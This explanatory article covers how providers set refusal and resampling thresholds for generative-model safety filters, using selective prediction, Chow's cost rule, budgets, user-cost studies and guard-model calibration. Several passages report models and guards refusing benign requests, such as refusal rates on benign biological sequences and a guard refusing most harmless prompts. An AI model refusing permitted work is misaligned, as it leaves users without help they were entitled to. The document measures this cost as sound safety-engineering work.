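# Setting refusal and resampling thresholds for generative models under a risk budget

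## How refusal and resampling thresholds work

A generative model produces text, images or other material in response to a request. Some of its responses are harmful, and others are near copies of what the user has already seen. The model's provider can retrain it, but can also add a cheaper check between the model and the user. Software scores each response and compares the score with a fixed number, called the threshold. If the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the software changes what the user receives.

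An unsafety score is a number computed for a prompt and a response, and it should rise with the chance that the response is harmful. When the score is too high, the system withholds the response, which is called a refusal or, in the statistical literature, an abstention. A diversity score measures how much a response differs from others to the same prompt, or how varied a set of responses is. When this score is too low, the system resamples by drawing another response from the model, possibly with a changed prompt.

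Refusing a request leaves the user without an answer, and resampling takes computation and time, so the provider sets a budget for each. It then uses requests it has already collected to estimate which thresholds will stay within those budgets on new requests. This is difficult mainly because the scores are imperfect and the collection is finite.

### One request, two checks

Suppose a user asks an image generator for four drawings of a bar fight for a comic. The system samples a response, which in this case is a set of four images, and computes an unsafety score of 0.62. This is below the refusal threshold of 0.70, so the response passes. But its diversity score is 0.20 because the four drawings are almost the same, and the provider requires at least 0.30. The system therefore samples a new set from the model with an added instruction to vary the scene. If the diversity score had been 0.35,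 the user would have received the original drawings.

The order of the checks matters. Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, a method for setting several thresholds at once, rank the scores by priority, and the first threshold that a response violates settles the outcome. A response that is both too unsafe and too repetitive leads to a refusal, and the provider pays nothing for a resample. Each request thus has exactly one of three outcomes. Write U for the unsafety score, D for the diversity score, λ₁ and λ₂ for the two thresholds, and C₁ and C₂ for the costs of a refusal and a resample. The average cost per request is then

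- for refusals, C₁ × P(U > λ₁);
- for resamples, C₂ × P(U ≤ λ₁ and D < λ₂).

Joshi and colleagues negate the diversity score so that both checks flag values that are too high, which doesn't change how the system behaves. Their checks apply only to the first draw, so the user receives the resampled output unchecked. A provider that wants to screen the replacement as well has to add that step and account for the extra resources it uses.

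Lowering λ₁ from 0.70 to 0.60 would turn the comic request from a resample into a refusal. In general, a lower refusal threshold means more refusals and fewer unsafe first draws shown to users. It also means fewer resamples, since fewer responses reach the second check. Raising λ₁ has the opposite effects, so a provider that raises it to reduce refusals may have to resample more often. Raising the diversity threshold, λ₂, increases the number of resamples but doesn't change the number of refusals.

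*RISA* (2026), a study of refusal calibration in language models, varied the refusal threshold across models and test sets. Raising the threshold slightly reduced refusals of harmless prompts in some cases, but it could also reduce safety on harmful ones. The paper concludes that a single hand-picked threshold is no substitute for one calibrated for each model.

### Selective prediction

The refusal half of this scheme is an old idea that statisticians call selective prediction, in which a predictor may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) studied machines that read printed characters from signals corrupted by worn print and electrical noise. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. As an alternative, he minimised the error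 rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

Chow assumed that the designer knew the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the problem for machine learning, which has to work from samples. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers. Risk is its average loss on those cases, calculated by dividing the expected loss from answered cases by the coverage. Neither number means much without the other, because a classifier can avoid all errors by rejecting every case.

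El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the tradeoff between error and rejection in the most favorable setting, where one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. With finitely many candidates, a learner can guarantee zero error and still answer a large share of cases, and the rejected share shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the sample size. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, they constructed a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero error must reject every case. They concluded that a very small error target can require an unacceptable rate of rejection.

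Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to modern networks. They used a trained image classifier's highest output as a confidence score and answered only when the score reached a threshold. They chose the threshold by binary search over about 5,000 labelled images, at each step comparing an upper confidence bound on the error among answered images with the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered every image. With a 5% error target, it answered 96% of the held-out test images. Lowering the target to 1% reduced this to 79%, with an error rate of 0.92% on the answered images. Each bound held with probability 99.9%.

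*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to handle the trade-off between risk and coverage. In the bounded-improvement model, the designer caps the risk and maximises coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses the best strategy for this case. In the bounded-abstention model, the designer sets a minimum coverage and minimises the risk. A provider with a budget for refusals is using the bounded-abstention model, and learns how much harm remains only after setting the threshold.

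### What changes for generative models

The same framework applies to language-model abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) treats the model as the predictor and compares methods at matched coverage, adjusting the acceptance threshold until two systems answer the same share of questions and then checking which is wrong less often. However, three features of generation fit the older theory poorly.

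A prompt usually has many acceptable responses, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. If the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, the largest one is the best possible confidence score. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that this approach doesn't carry over to image captioning. The set of possible sentences is unbounded, so normalising probabilities over it is not feasible, and several different captions can fit one picture. A generative model therefore needs a separate confidence score and a rule for what counts as a failure.

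Each response is also a random draw. The same prompt can yield a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next, so the label "unsafe" applies to a prompt and response together, not to the prompt alone. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves that its guarantee still holds with a single draw per problem, provided that the same random procedure, applied independently each time, generates both the calibration answers and the later ones. A provider breaks this condition if it calibrates at one sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are) and serves users at another.

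Finally, the system can try again. A second draw from a generative model may be better than the first, whereas rerunning an ordinary classifier on the same picture returns the same label. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Conformal Language Modeling, that calibrates repeated sampling and rejection to yield a set with at least one acceptable response at a specified rate. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a method that shifts the model's sampling distribution towards reliable and useful responses, because filters that remove doubtful claims from a finished response often leave it incomplete or unhelpful and cannot recover what they removed.

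### Budgets, harm rates and guarantees

The provider sets its thresholds using a calibration set of requests reserved for this purpose, with their scores and, where needed, labels. The calculation treats these requests as stand-ins for future ones. This is valid when the calibration and future requests are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one unchanging stream of users meet this condition. It fails if, for example, the provider calibrates on homework questions collected in term time and then receives requests from a horror-fiction site that signs up in the summer.

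An intervention budget limits the average cost per request of refusals or of resamples. A harm budget limits the rate of unsafe responses shown to users. The two are easy to confuse because both constrain a threshold on the same score, but a refusal budget rules out thresholds that are too low, while a harm budget usually rules out thresholds that are too high. If the score separates harmful from harmless responses poorly, there may be no threshold that satisfies both budgets. The guarantee of *MultiRisk* covers only intervention budgets.

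Capping interventions against legitimate messages can leave users more exposed to bad ones. In email screening, *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) capped the rate at which a language-model classifier triggered such interventions. For Claude Sonnet 4, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate messages. The share of bad messages caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%, so the classifier missed about twice as many as before.

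The harm rate can be calculated with either of two denominators. The overall harm rate is the number of unsafe responses shown divided by the number of requests. The harm rate among shown responses, also called selective risk or the false omission rate, divides the same number by the number of responses shown. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, refuses 200 and answers 800, and 8 of the answers are unsafe. The overall rate is 0.8% and the rate among shown responses is 1%. If the provider tightens the threshold and the system refuses 300 more requests, all of which would have received safe answers, the overall rate stays at 0.8% but the rate among shown responses rises to 1.6%. Tightening the refusal threshold can never raise the overall rate of unsafe first draws shown, but it can raise or lower the rate among shown responses, which makes that rate harder to control.

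*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for software agents that operate mobile phones, bounds the chance that a proposed action is both harmful and executed without supervision. The paper says a budget of 0.01 means that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula divides by all proposed actions. If the agent executes only half of them without supervision, the same bound allows up to 2% of those to be harmful.

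Guarantees also come in two strengths. An average guarantee keeps the error rate within budget on average over possible calibration sets and future requests. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* gives an example with 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% budget for wrong answers. The chosen cutoff lets through at most 18 wrong calibration answers. Counting the next, unseen problem as a possible nineteenth gives an expected rate of at most 19/301, or 6.31%. An unlucky calibration set can still produce a cutoff whose true error rate exceeds the budget, as long as lower rates from other sets offset it.

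A high-probability guarantee is stricter than an average one because the bound must hold for the chosen threshold itself, except with a small stated probability over calibration sets. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) seeks such a guarantee for the error among the outputs a system releases. If a provider with a harm budget of 1% repeated its calibration on a hundred independent calibration sets, an average guarantee would permit fifty thresholds with a true harm rate of 0.5% and fifty with 1.5%. A high-probability guarantee with a 10% allowance for failure would permit only about ten thresholds with a rate above 1%.

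The stricter promise needs more data. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) calculates that, for an error budget of 5% and the same 10% allowance, at least 45 calibration examples must pass the threshold, even if none of them is wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, all 45 would still be correct by luck almost 10% of the time (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.099). With fewer examples, that chance would exceed the 10% allowance.

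### A running example

In this invented example, a provider has collected 999 calibration requests, each with one response from the model, an unsafety score and a diversity score. Reviewers have labelled 30 of the responses unsafe. A refusal costs 1 unit and a resample costs 0.2 units. The provider will spend at most 0.05 units per request on refusals and 0.03 units per request on resamples. The costs are taken as given because finding them is a separate problem.

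Dividing each budget by its cost shows that the provider can refuse 5% of requests and resample 15%. Because these costs are constant, the provider needs only the scores to check either budget. It needs the 30 labels if it also wants to estimate or limit the harm that reaches users. The labels describe only first draws, so they provide no information about the replacements that resampling would produce.

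Without a filter, 30 of the 999 responses, about 3%, would reach users and be unsafe. The refusal budget allows roughly fifty refusals for this many responses. If the unsafety score ranked all 30 unsafe responses above every harmless one, the provider could withhold all 30 and have about twenty refusals left. With a real score, some of the fifty refusals will fall on harmless responses and some of the 30 unsafe responses will score below the threshold, and neither budget limits how many.

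## Pricing refusals, resamples and unsafe responses

In the running example, a refusal is priced at 1 unit and a resample at 0.2 units, but no price is set for an unsafe response. A provider that sets this third price can calculate the refusal threshold directly instead of deriving it from a budget.

### Chow's cost rule

Let p be the probability that a particular response is harmful, H the cost of showing a harmful response, and C the cost of refusing. Showing the response costs pH on average. Refusing costs C, whatever the response contained. Refusing is therefore cheaper when pH > C, which gives the rule

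- refuse when p > C/H.

Chow's rule for character readers has the same form, with a misread character in place of a harmful response. In *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025) state the rule for language models, which should answer only if the expected loss from answering is no greater than the loss assigned to rejection. Losses are scaled so that the worst error has a loss of 1.

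A provider might reasonably hold that withholding a harmful response costs nothing, because no legitimate user loses anything. A refusal then costs C only if the response was harmless, which has probability 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)C, so the rule becomes

- refuse when p > C/(C + H).

With C = 1 and H = 50, the refusal threshold is 2% under the first rule and 1/51, or 1.96%, under the second. The two rules differ much only when C and H are close. If they are equal, nothing is refused under the first rule, while the second rule refuses anything more likely to be harmful than not. Safety filters usually deal with harms much worse than a refusal, so the simpler C/H is good enough.

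The rule applies to each response separately and does not limit the number of refusals. It takes a probability as input, so a provider can use it with an unsafety score only if the score is calibrated.

### The price implied by a budget

The same formula can be used to calculate, from a provider's refusal threshold, how much worse it treats an unsafe response than a refusal. A provider that refuses above a harm probability of 10% is acting as if an unsafe response were only about ten times as bad as a refusal. A threshold derived from a risk budget also implies such a ratio, though the provider usually hasn't written it down.

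In the running example, the refusal budget allows about fifty refusals among 999 responses. Suppose the fifty highest-scoring responses include 20 of the 30 unsafe ones, but the ten lowest-scoring of those fifty include just one. Raising the threshold enough to release those ten would avoid ten refusals and let one more unsafe response through. If the provider is content with the current threshold, it treats an unsafe response as about as bad as ten refusals. This ratio depends on the responses near the threshold, not on the 40% unsafe rate among all fifty refusals. If the provider believes an unsafe response is as bad as 50 refusals (H = 50), it should lower the threshold until only one in fifty of the responses at the threshold is unsafe, and its 5% budget is too small.

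In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) express computation, waiting time, errors and abstentions in dollars. Under regularity conditions, each set of prices leads to the same choice of system as some set of budgets, and vice versa. Economists call the price implied by a budget a shadow price.

This price depends on the traffic. Suppose the share of harmful requests doubles and the provider recalibrates to the same 5% refusal budget. More of the refusals go to clearly harmful responses, so the harm probability at the threshold rises. The implied price of an unsafe response then falls, even though the provider has not judged harm to be less serious.

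### Putting a number on harm

Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the amount that the organisation running the system would pay to avoid one. In their medical diagnosis example, they start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, with two thirds of lawsuits arising from a genuine error. They also assume one error per 100 diagnoses. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or 1 in 1,500, so the expected payout per error is about $333. They also give a rounder figure of about $1,000 per error. If a refusal costs $1, refusing is cheaper than answering when the chance of error is above 0.3% using the first figure, or 0.1% using the second.

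The calculation includes only what the medical side pays out, so it omits harm to injured patients who never sue. The gap between payouts and harm is likely to be wider for a chatbot. When a response helps one person harass another, the victim isn't a customer and may never learn which system was involved. A price based on the provider's own losses would then be far below the harm done.

When prices are uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices, because the best model often stays the same across much of the range. That stability is less reassuring when setting a threshold, because the threshold changes whenever H changes.

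### What a refusal costs the user

Evidence on C is better, though it comes in several units. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversation logs from 15 deployed language models to estimate how many users leave after a refusal. Because the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, Kireyev could compare how often users sent another message after each kind of first response. The comparison included only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky.

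In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal clearly reduced the share of users who continued the conversation. The reductions ranged from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o to 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. The estimate for one of these, GPT-3.5-turbo, was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users who retried the refused request. Users who send another message are therefore not always satisfied, so the measure can understate how much a refusal puts users off. It also misses people who finish the conversation but don't come back the next month.

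A provider can convert such a drop into money. If refusals reduce the share of conversations that continue by 10 percentage points, and a continued conversation is worth 50 cents, this part of C is 5 cents.

Votes and ratings suggest a larger penalty for refusing. Kireyev cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models. Win rates fell from 36% to 8% when models refused on ethical grounds, but the study didn't adjust for differences between refused and answered prompts.

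In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people 18 questions with answers. Some answers were correct, some were false, and none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. A bare refusal scored about 1.2. Correct and false answers together scored about 1.9 points more than refusals, while correct answers scored only about 0.75 points more than false ones. Participants preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

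If a provider set both H and C from these ratings, H would be smaller than C, and the system would never refuse under Chow's rule. Satisfaction can help set the penalty for a refusal, but it is a poor guide to the penalty for a bad answer, because the user may not notice the problem or may not be the person harmed. Refusing some questions also did not lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate. The refusals in this experiment concerned missing or conflicting information, so the size of the refusal penalty may not apply to safety refusals.

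### Who bears the refusals

An average cost per refusal doesn't show the large differences between users. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often three Anthropic models refused to engage with biological sequences. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the benign sequences and 82.8% of the toxins, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% of the benign sequences and 76.4% of the toxins, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. Opus therefore refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet, but less than a fifth as many benign sequences.

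Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

Such test sets don't give the refusal rate in ordinary use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guardrails contribute to refusals, calls the hard version of the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench a worst case, because its compilers selected harmless prompts that look dangerous. The scores still show which users a filter is likely to obstruct. A provider can respond by varying C, as Joshi and colleagues do when they let the cost of an intervention depend on the request. If refusing a toxicologist costs 5 units and H is still 50, the threshold for that user rises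 from 2% to 10%. An attacker can also claim to be a toxicologist, so the provider would need better evidence than the wording of the prompt, such as a verified account.

### What deployed filters cost

Refusal rates are far lower on production traffic. *Exstill* (2026), which summarises how large developers screen their traffic, reports that the first Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say these increases limit the system's use. Their replacement flagged 0.05% of production traffic when they ran it in the background of the live service. At that rate, refusals would fall from about 3,800 to 500 per million requests. *Exstill* puts the newer system's computational overhead at roughly 1%.

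Part of the saving in compute comes from scrutinizing some requests more than others. In an intermediate design, a small classifier screened all exchanges and passed about 10% of them to a second classifier that used about three times as much compute. The second stage therefore added about 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 units of compute for every unit used by the first, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. A false alarm at the first stage only sent the exchange to the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses signals the language model has already computed while writing its response. The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as their design with a single large classifier.

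These filters screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their refusal rates aren't a suitable target for a filter that also covers harassment or self-harm. For comparison, the running example's 5% refusal budget is a hundred times the newer rate.

Every request incurs the cost of running the filter, whether or not the system refuses it. This cost therefore doesn't change the best threshold, but it does affect whether the filter is worth having. In the example above, 50 refusals cost 50 units and prevent 20 unsafe responses, which would have cost 1,000 units at H = 50. The filter is worth having if running it costs less than 950 units over the 999 requests.

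A filter that uses less computation can still be more expensive overall if it refuses more benign prompts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* compares two guards that wrap a model in extra prompts, ECSO and SAGE. ECSO makes up to four model calls per query. SAGE cost less per query on Google's Gemini under one type of attack, but it refused between 76% and 100% of benign prompts there. ECSO cost only $0.00086 per query on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the cost of a few unnecessary refusals would outweigh any saving on tokens.

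### The price of a resample

A resample costs the provider tokens and costs the user time. Zellinger and Thomson calculate the token cost by multiplying the number of input tokens by their price, doing the same for output tokens, and adding the two. They charge for waiting by the second. The cost of one more draw is then

- (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + (seconds of delay × price per second).

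Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens and a response has 800, at invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The tokens for a resample then cost $0.0045. If the resample takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $1 a minute, which Zellinger and Thomson suggest as a possible figure for medical note-taking, the wait costs about $0.167, roughly 37 times as much as the tokens. For an overnight batch job with nobody waiting, only the token cost would count.

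This affects when to draw the second response. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for pricing model outputs, notes that running several attempts in parallel takes roughly as long as running one. A provider could therefore draw two responses for every request and keep the second in reserve, at an extra cost of $0.0045 per request. If it instead resamples only when the first response is too repetitive, and 15% are, the average extra cost is 0.15 × $0.171, or about $0.026 per request. At these prices, the reserve draw is cheaper whenever the system would resample more than about 2.6% of requests. A cap on the number of extra draws would rule out this approach even though it costs less.

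The delay also limits what a safety check can do, because a check that finishes after the user has read the response can't withhold it. *Exstill* describes how OpenAI keeps waiting times down by using small classifiers to select what its slower Safety Reasoner assesses, and by sometimes running the slower check asynchronously.

Whether to resample depends on how much the new draw is likely to improve on the first. Let D be the loss from giving the user a response that is too repetitive, q the chance that the user would find the first draw too repetitive, and q′ the same chance for a new draw. Resampling is worthwhile when (q − q′)D exceeds the loss from resampling itself. If that loss is 0.2 units and D = 1, the new draw has to lower the chance of a too-repetitive response by more than 20 percentage points.

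Resampling also adds expected harm if the system doesn't check the replacement for safety. Suppose the first draw has passed the refusal check and has a 1% chance of being harmful, while the unchecked replacement has a 3% chance, the rate for unfiltered responses in the running example. At H = 50, the swap adds (0.03 − 0.01) × 50 = 1 unit of expected harm. This raises the price of a resample from the listed 0.2 units to 1.2, more than the price of a refusal. The true increase is probably smaller, because prompts whose first draw passed the check are likely to be safer than average, but even a rise of half a percentage point in the chance of harm would more than double the listed price.

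### Partial answers and warnings

Some forms of refusal annoy users more than others. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate a total of 3,840 responses. Each participant played someone with either a harmless or a malicious motive and put requests to four chatbots. The responses ranged from flat refusal to full compliance. The table gives the average loss of satisfaction on a 7-point scale.

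| Response | Loss compared with full compliance |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 3.45 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | 2.74 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.68 |
| Partial answer | 1.41 |

The partial answers gave general information without usable details and didn't mention that anything was missing. Some of their advantage may come from users not realising that the chatbot had held something back. A provider that discloses the omission, as honesty seems to require, might not get the full benefit.

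Explanations also helped in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, but only at the lower of two refusal rates. With two refusals in 18 responses, giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations may therefore be worth less to a provider that refuses often, although both rates in the experiment were far above those of the deployed filters.

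Chow's rule extends to these options. Suppose a partial answer costs the user c and leaves a fraction r of the harm in place. Its expected cost is c + rpH, compared with pH for the full response and C for a refusal. The provider chooses the cheapest of the three, which gives two cuts:

- switch from the full response to a partial answer when p > c / ((1 − r)H);
- switch from a partial answer to a refusal when p > (C − c) / (rH).

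Zheng and colleagues found that a partial answer reduces satisfaction by 41% as much as a direct refusal does, so a rough estimate is c = 0.41 when C = 1. If H = 50 and the partial answer removes 80% of the harm, the system should give full responses up to a harm probability of 1.0%, partial answers from there to 5.9%, and refusals above that. Compared with the single 2% cutoff, this leaves more users without a full response but refuses far fewer of them.

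If the partial answer removes only 40% of the harm, it never has the lowest expected loss. In general, it is worth using only if the share of harm it removes is greater than its penalty as a share of a refusal's, here 41%. A warning has an even smaller penalty. Joshi and colleagues give the example of placing "I am highly uncertain" before a response, and rank its penalty below that of abstention because it is less likely to drive the user away. A warning can remove much of the harm when the danger is that the user will believe a mistake, but it removes almost none when placed before working instructions for a weapon, since the user still has the instructions.

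### Choosing between prices and budgets

Prices let a provider compare changes that improve one quantity but worsen another. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, studied cascades, in which a small model passes difficult queries to larger ones. They scored each system by its error probability, plus one price times its average computation, plus another price times its abstention probability. An error has a price of 1 on this scale, so the price of an abstention is C/H. They then let the small models abstain on queries that the largest model would probably also decline, instead of passing them on.

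Across six benchmarks and a range of prices, early abstention increased abstentions by 4.1% on average, but reduced computation costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. The combined loss fell by 2.2% on average, though changes on individual benchmarks ranged from a 2% increase to a 7.3% reduction. A provider that had already used up its refusal budget would have to reject this change, even though pricing each outcome could show that it was worth making, particularly where computation is expensive and the price assigned to abstention is low.

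Zellinger and Thomson suspect that researchers favour budgets because the IT industry works with fixed service targets. They argue that a cap on costs makes less sense once AI does work that earns revenue. This is a good argument against a tight limit on computation, but providers do face some real limits. If a team can review 400 appeals against refusals a day, the 401st costs far more than the first, which a constant C doesn't reflect. A contract or regulator may also set a maximum rate of harm that the provider can't trade against anything else.

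Prices require calibrated probabilities and an agreed H. If a response scores 2% when the true probability is 1%, the rule with C = 1 and H = 50 will refuse it even though its expected harm is only half of C. A refusal budget requires neither, so it works even if the scores aren't probabilities. Prices therefore suit settings such as customer support, where the provider can look up what past mistakes cost in refunds and lost customers. A budget is better for a public chatbot whose staff can't agree on how many refusals one harmful response is worth.

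Such a provider can still find out what trade-off its budget implies by setting the threshold from the budget and having reviewers label a sample of responses that score close to the threshold. If 20 out of 200 are harmful, the budget implies that one unsafe response is as bad as about ten refusals. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 7 to 15, so a provider that believes the ratio should be 50 can conclude that its refusal budget is too small.

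## Scoring unsafety and collecting calibration data

Chow's rule requires calibrated scores. A provider can meet a refusal budget with any score, but refusals prevent little harm unless harmful responses tend to score higher than harmless ones.

### Where the scores come from

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Most guard models generate their verdict as text and, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out, don't directly output a probability for each class. The provider can still get a score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words where the verdict appears.

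A guard model's token probabilities can be turned into an unsafety score in more than one way. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar) scores Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, by adding up the probability of every variant of the word "Unsafe". *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of content moderators, uses only the probabilities of the two permitted verdicts and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06, "safe" 0.02 and other words the rest, the first method yields 0.06 and the second 0.75, so a threshold set for one method won't work for the other.

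A guard's score also reflects its developer's policy. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's tests.

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge if its prompt asks for a verdict. When a provider hides word probabilities, the judge can state its confidence instead, for example from 1 to 10. Hu found these stated confidences better calibrated than word probabilities in all six general models tested, but worse at separating correct verdicts from mistakes. A ten-point scale also allows few distinct thresholds.

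When a judge reasons before answering, its verdict usually follows from the reasoning it has already written, so the verdict's probability is close to 0 or 1. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at one of these extremes. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

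Probes, like the one in the newer Constitutional Classifiers, score text using the deployed model's activations (its internal numbers). The simplest kind, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the activations at each token (a word or part of a word) by learned weights, averages the results over the text and converts the average to a number between 0 and 1. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues also built probes that keep only the highest-scoring tokens.

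Those probes use only the prompt, so every response to a given prompt gets the same score, and a threshold can't separate the harmful responses from the harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues score the response together with its prompt, because some responses look harmless on their own.

### Ranking and probability

Two statistics describe how good a score is. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error measures how far the scores are from working as probabilities. To calculate it, Messoudi and Mansar sort items into ten bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the actual share of positive items in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight.

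They tested several System One models, which return a score without generating text. The models' developers claim that these scores are calibrated probabilities. The table gives their results for one of these models, Jev, and for Qwen3Guard.

| Dataset | Jev: calibration error | Jev: AUROC | Qwen3Guard: calibration error | Qwen3Guard: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (harmful prompts) | 0.034 | 0.963 | 0.085 | 0.950 |
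| Aegis (harmful prompts) | 0.183 | 0.936 | 0.277 | 0.929 |
| S-Labs (prompt injection) | 0.185 | 0.947 | 0.474 | 0.968 |
| ATBench (unsafe agent actions) | 0.076 | 0.768 | not tested | not tested |
| StackOverflow (relevant documents) | 0.099 | 0.790 | not tested | not tested |
| SciDocs (relevant documents) | 0.290 | 0.917 | not tested | not tested |

Jev's calibration error varies more than fivefold across the four safety datasets. The full range is wider, from 0.034 on WildGuardMix to 0.29 on SciDocs, but SciDocs tests document relevance, so that range overstates the problem for a safety filter. Better calibration also doesn't guarantee better ranking. Jev is better calibrated on ATBench than on S-Labs, but it ranks much worse on ATBench.

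Qwen3Guard on S-Labs is the most extreme example of good ranking with poor calibration. It ranks attacks above harmless prompts 97% of the time, but its scores are off by 0.47 on average. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also found that Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers it tested but that its confidence was less reliable. Conversely, a scorer that gave every item the average harm rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank anything.

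Temperature scaling is a common way to correct poor calibration. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by one fitted number, T, and converts back. Hu fitted values of T from 2.7 to 9.0 for six general-purpose models, all of which were overconfident. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 when T is 2.7 and 0.62 when T is 9.0. The scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It can't correct poor ranking, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

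Chow's rule and the cuts for partial answers both need calibrated probabilities. Methods that choose a threshold by counting outcomes in calibration data don't, because they use only the order of the scores. Their guarantees still hold when the score ranks responses poorly, but the provider then has to refuse more harmless responses to reach the same harm rate, and may find no threshold that achieves it.

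### Why the tolerated risk is the wrong threshold

A provider that will tolerate a 1% harm rate among shown responses might simply refuse everything with a score of 0.01 or more. Messoudi and Mansar give an identity that shows what this would achieve. For the responses scoring below a threshold,

- harm rate among shown responses = their mean score + their mean calibration error.

Here the calibration error at a given score is the true harm rate of responses with that score, minus the score. The true harm rate among the responses shown therefore equals their average score plus their average calibration error. Errors keep their sign, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the average.

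Suppose the risk budget is 1%, the threshold is set to match at 0.01, and the shown responses have a mean score of 0.004. If the scores are calibrated, the harm rate is 0.4%, and the provider has refused more than it needed to, because the threshold limits the risk of every response shown while the budget limits only the average. If the true rates are on average 1.5 percentage points above the scores, the harm rate is 1.9%, almost twice the budget. On S-Labs, 47.8% of the prompts that Qwen3Guard scored below a threshold of 0.15 were attacks.

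A low overall calibration error doesn't rule this out. Messoudi and Mansar show that the harm rate can exceed the threshold by as much as the overall error (averaged without regard to sign) divided by the share of responses shown. If the overall error is 3.4%, Jev's best result, and the system shows 95% of responses, the excess could be 3.6 percentage points, more than three times a 1% budget. The label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had a calibration error of 1.5% after temperature scaling, which also exceeds the budget. The provider therefore has to measure harm among the responses it would show.

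### Collecting and splitting the data

The calibration set should start with a random sample of real requests, because a threshold chosen on one dataset can perform much worse on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose safe requests contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold of 0.5, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts.

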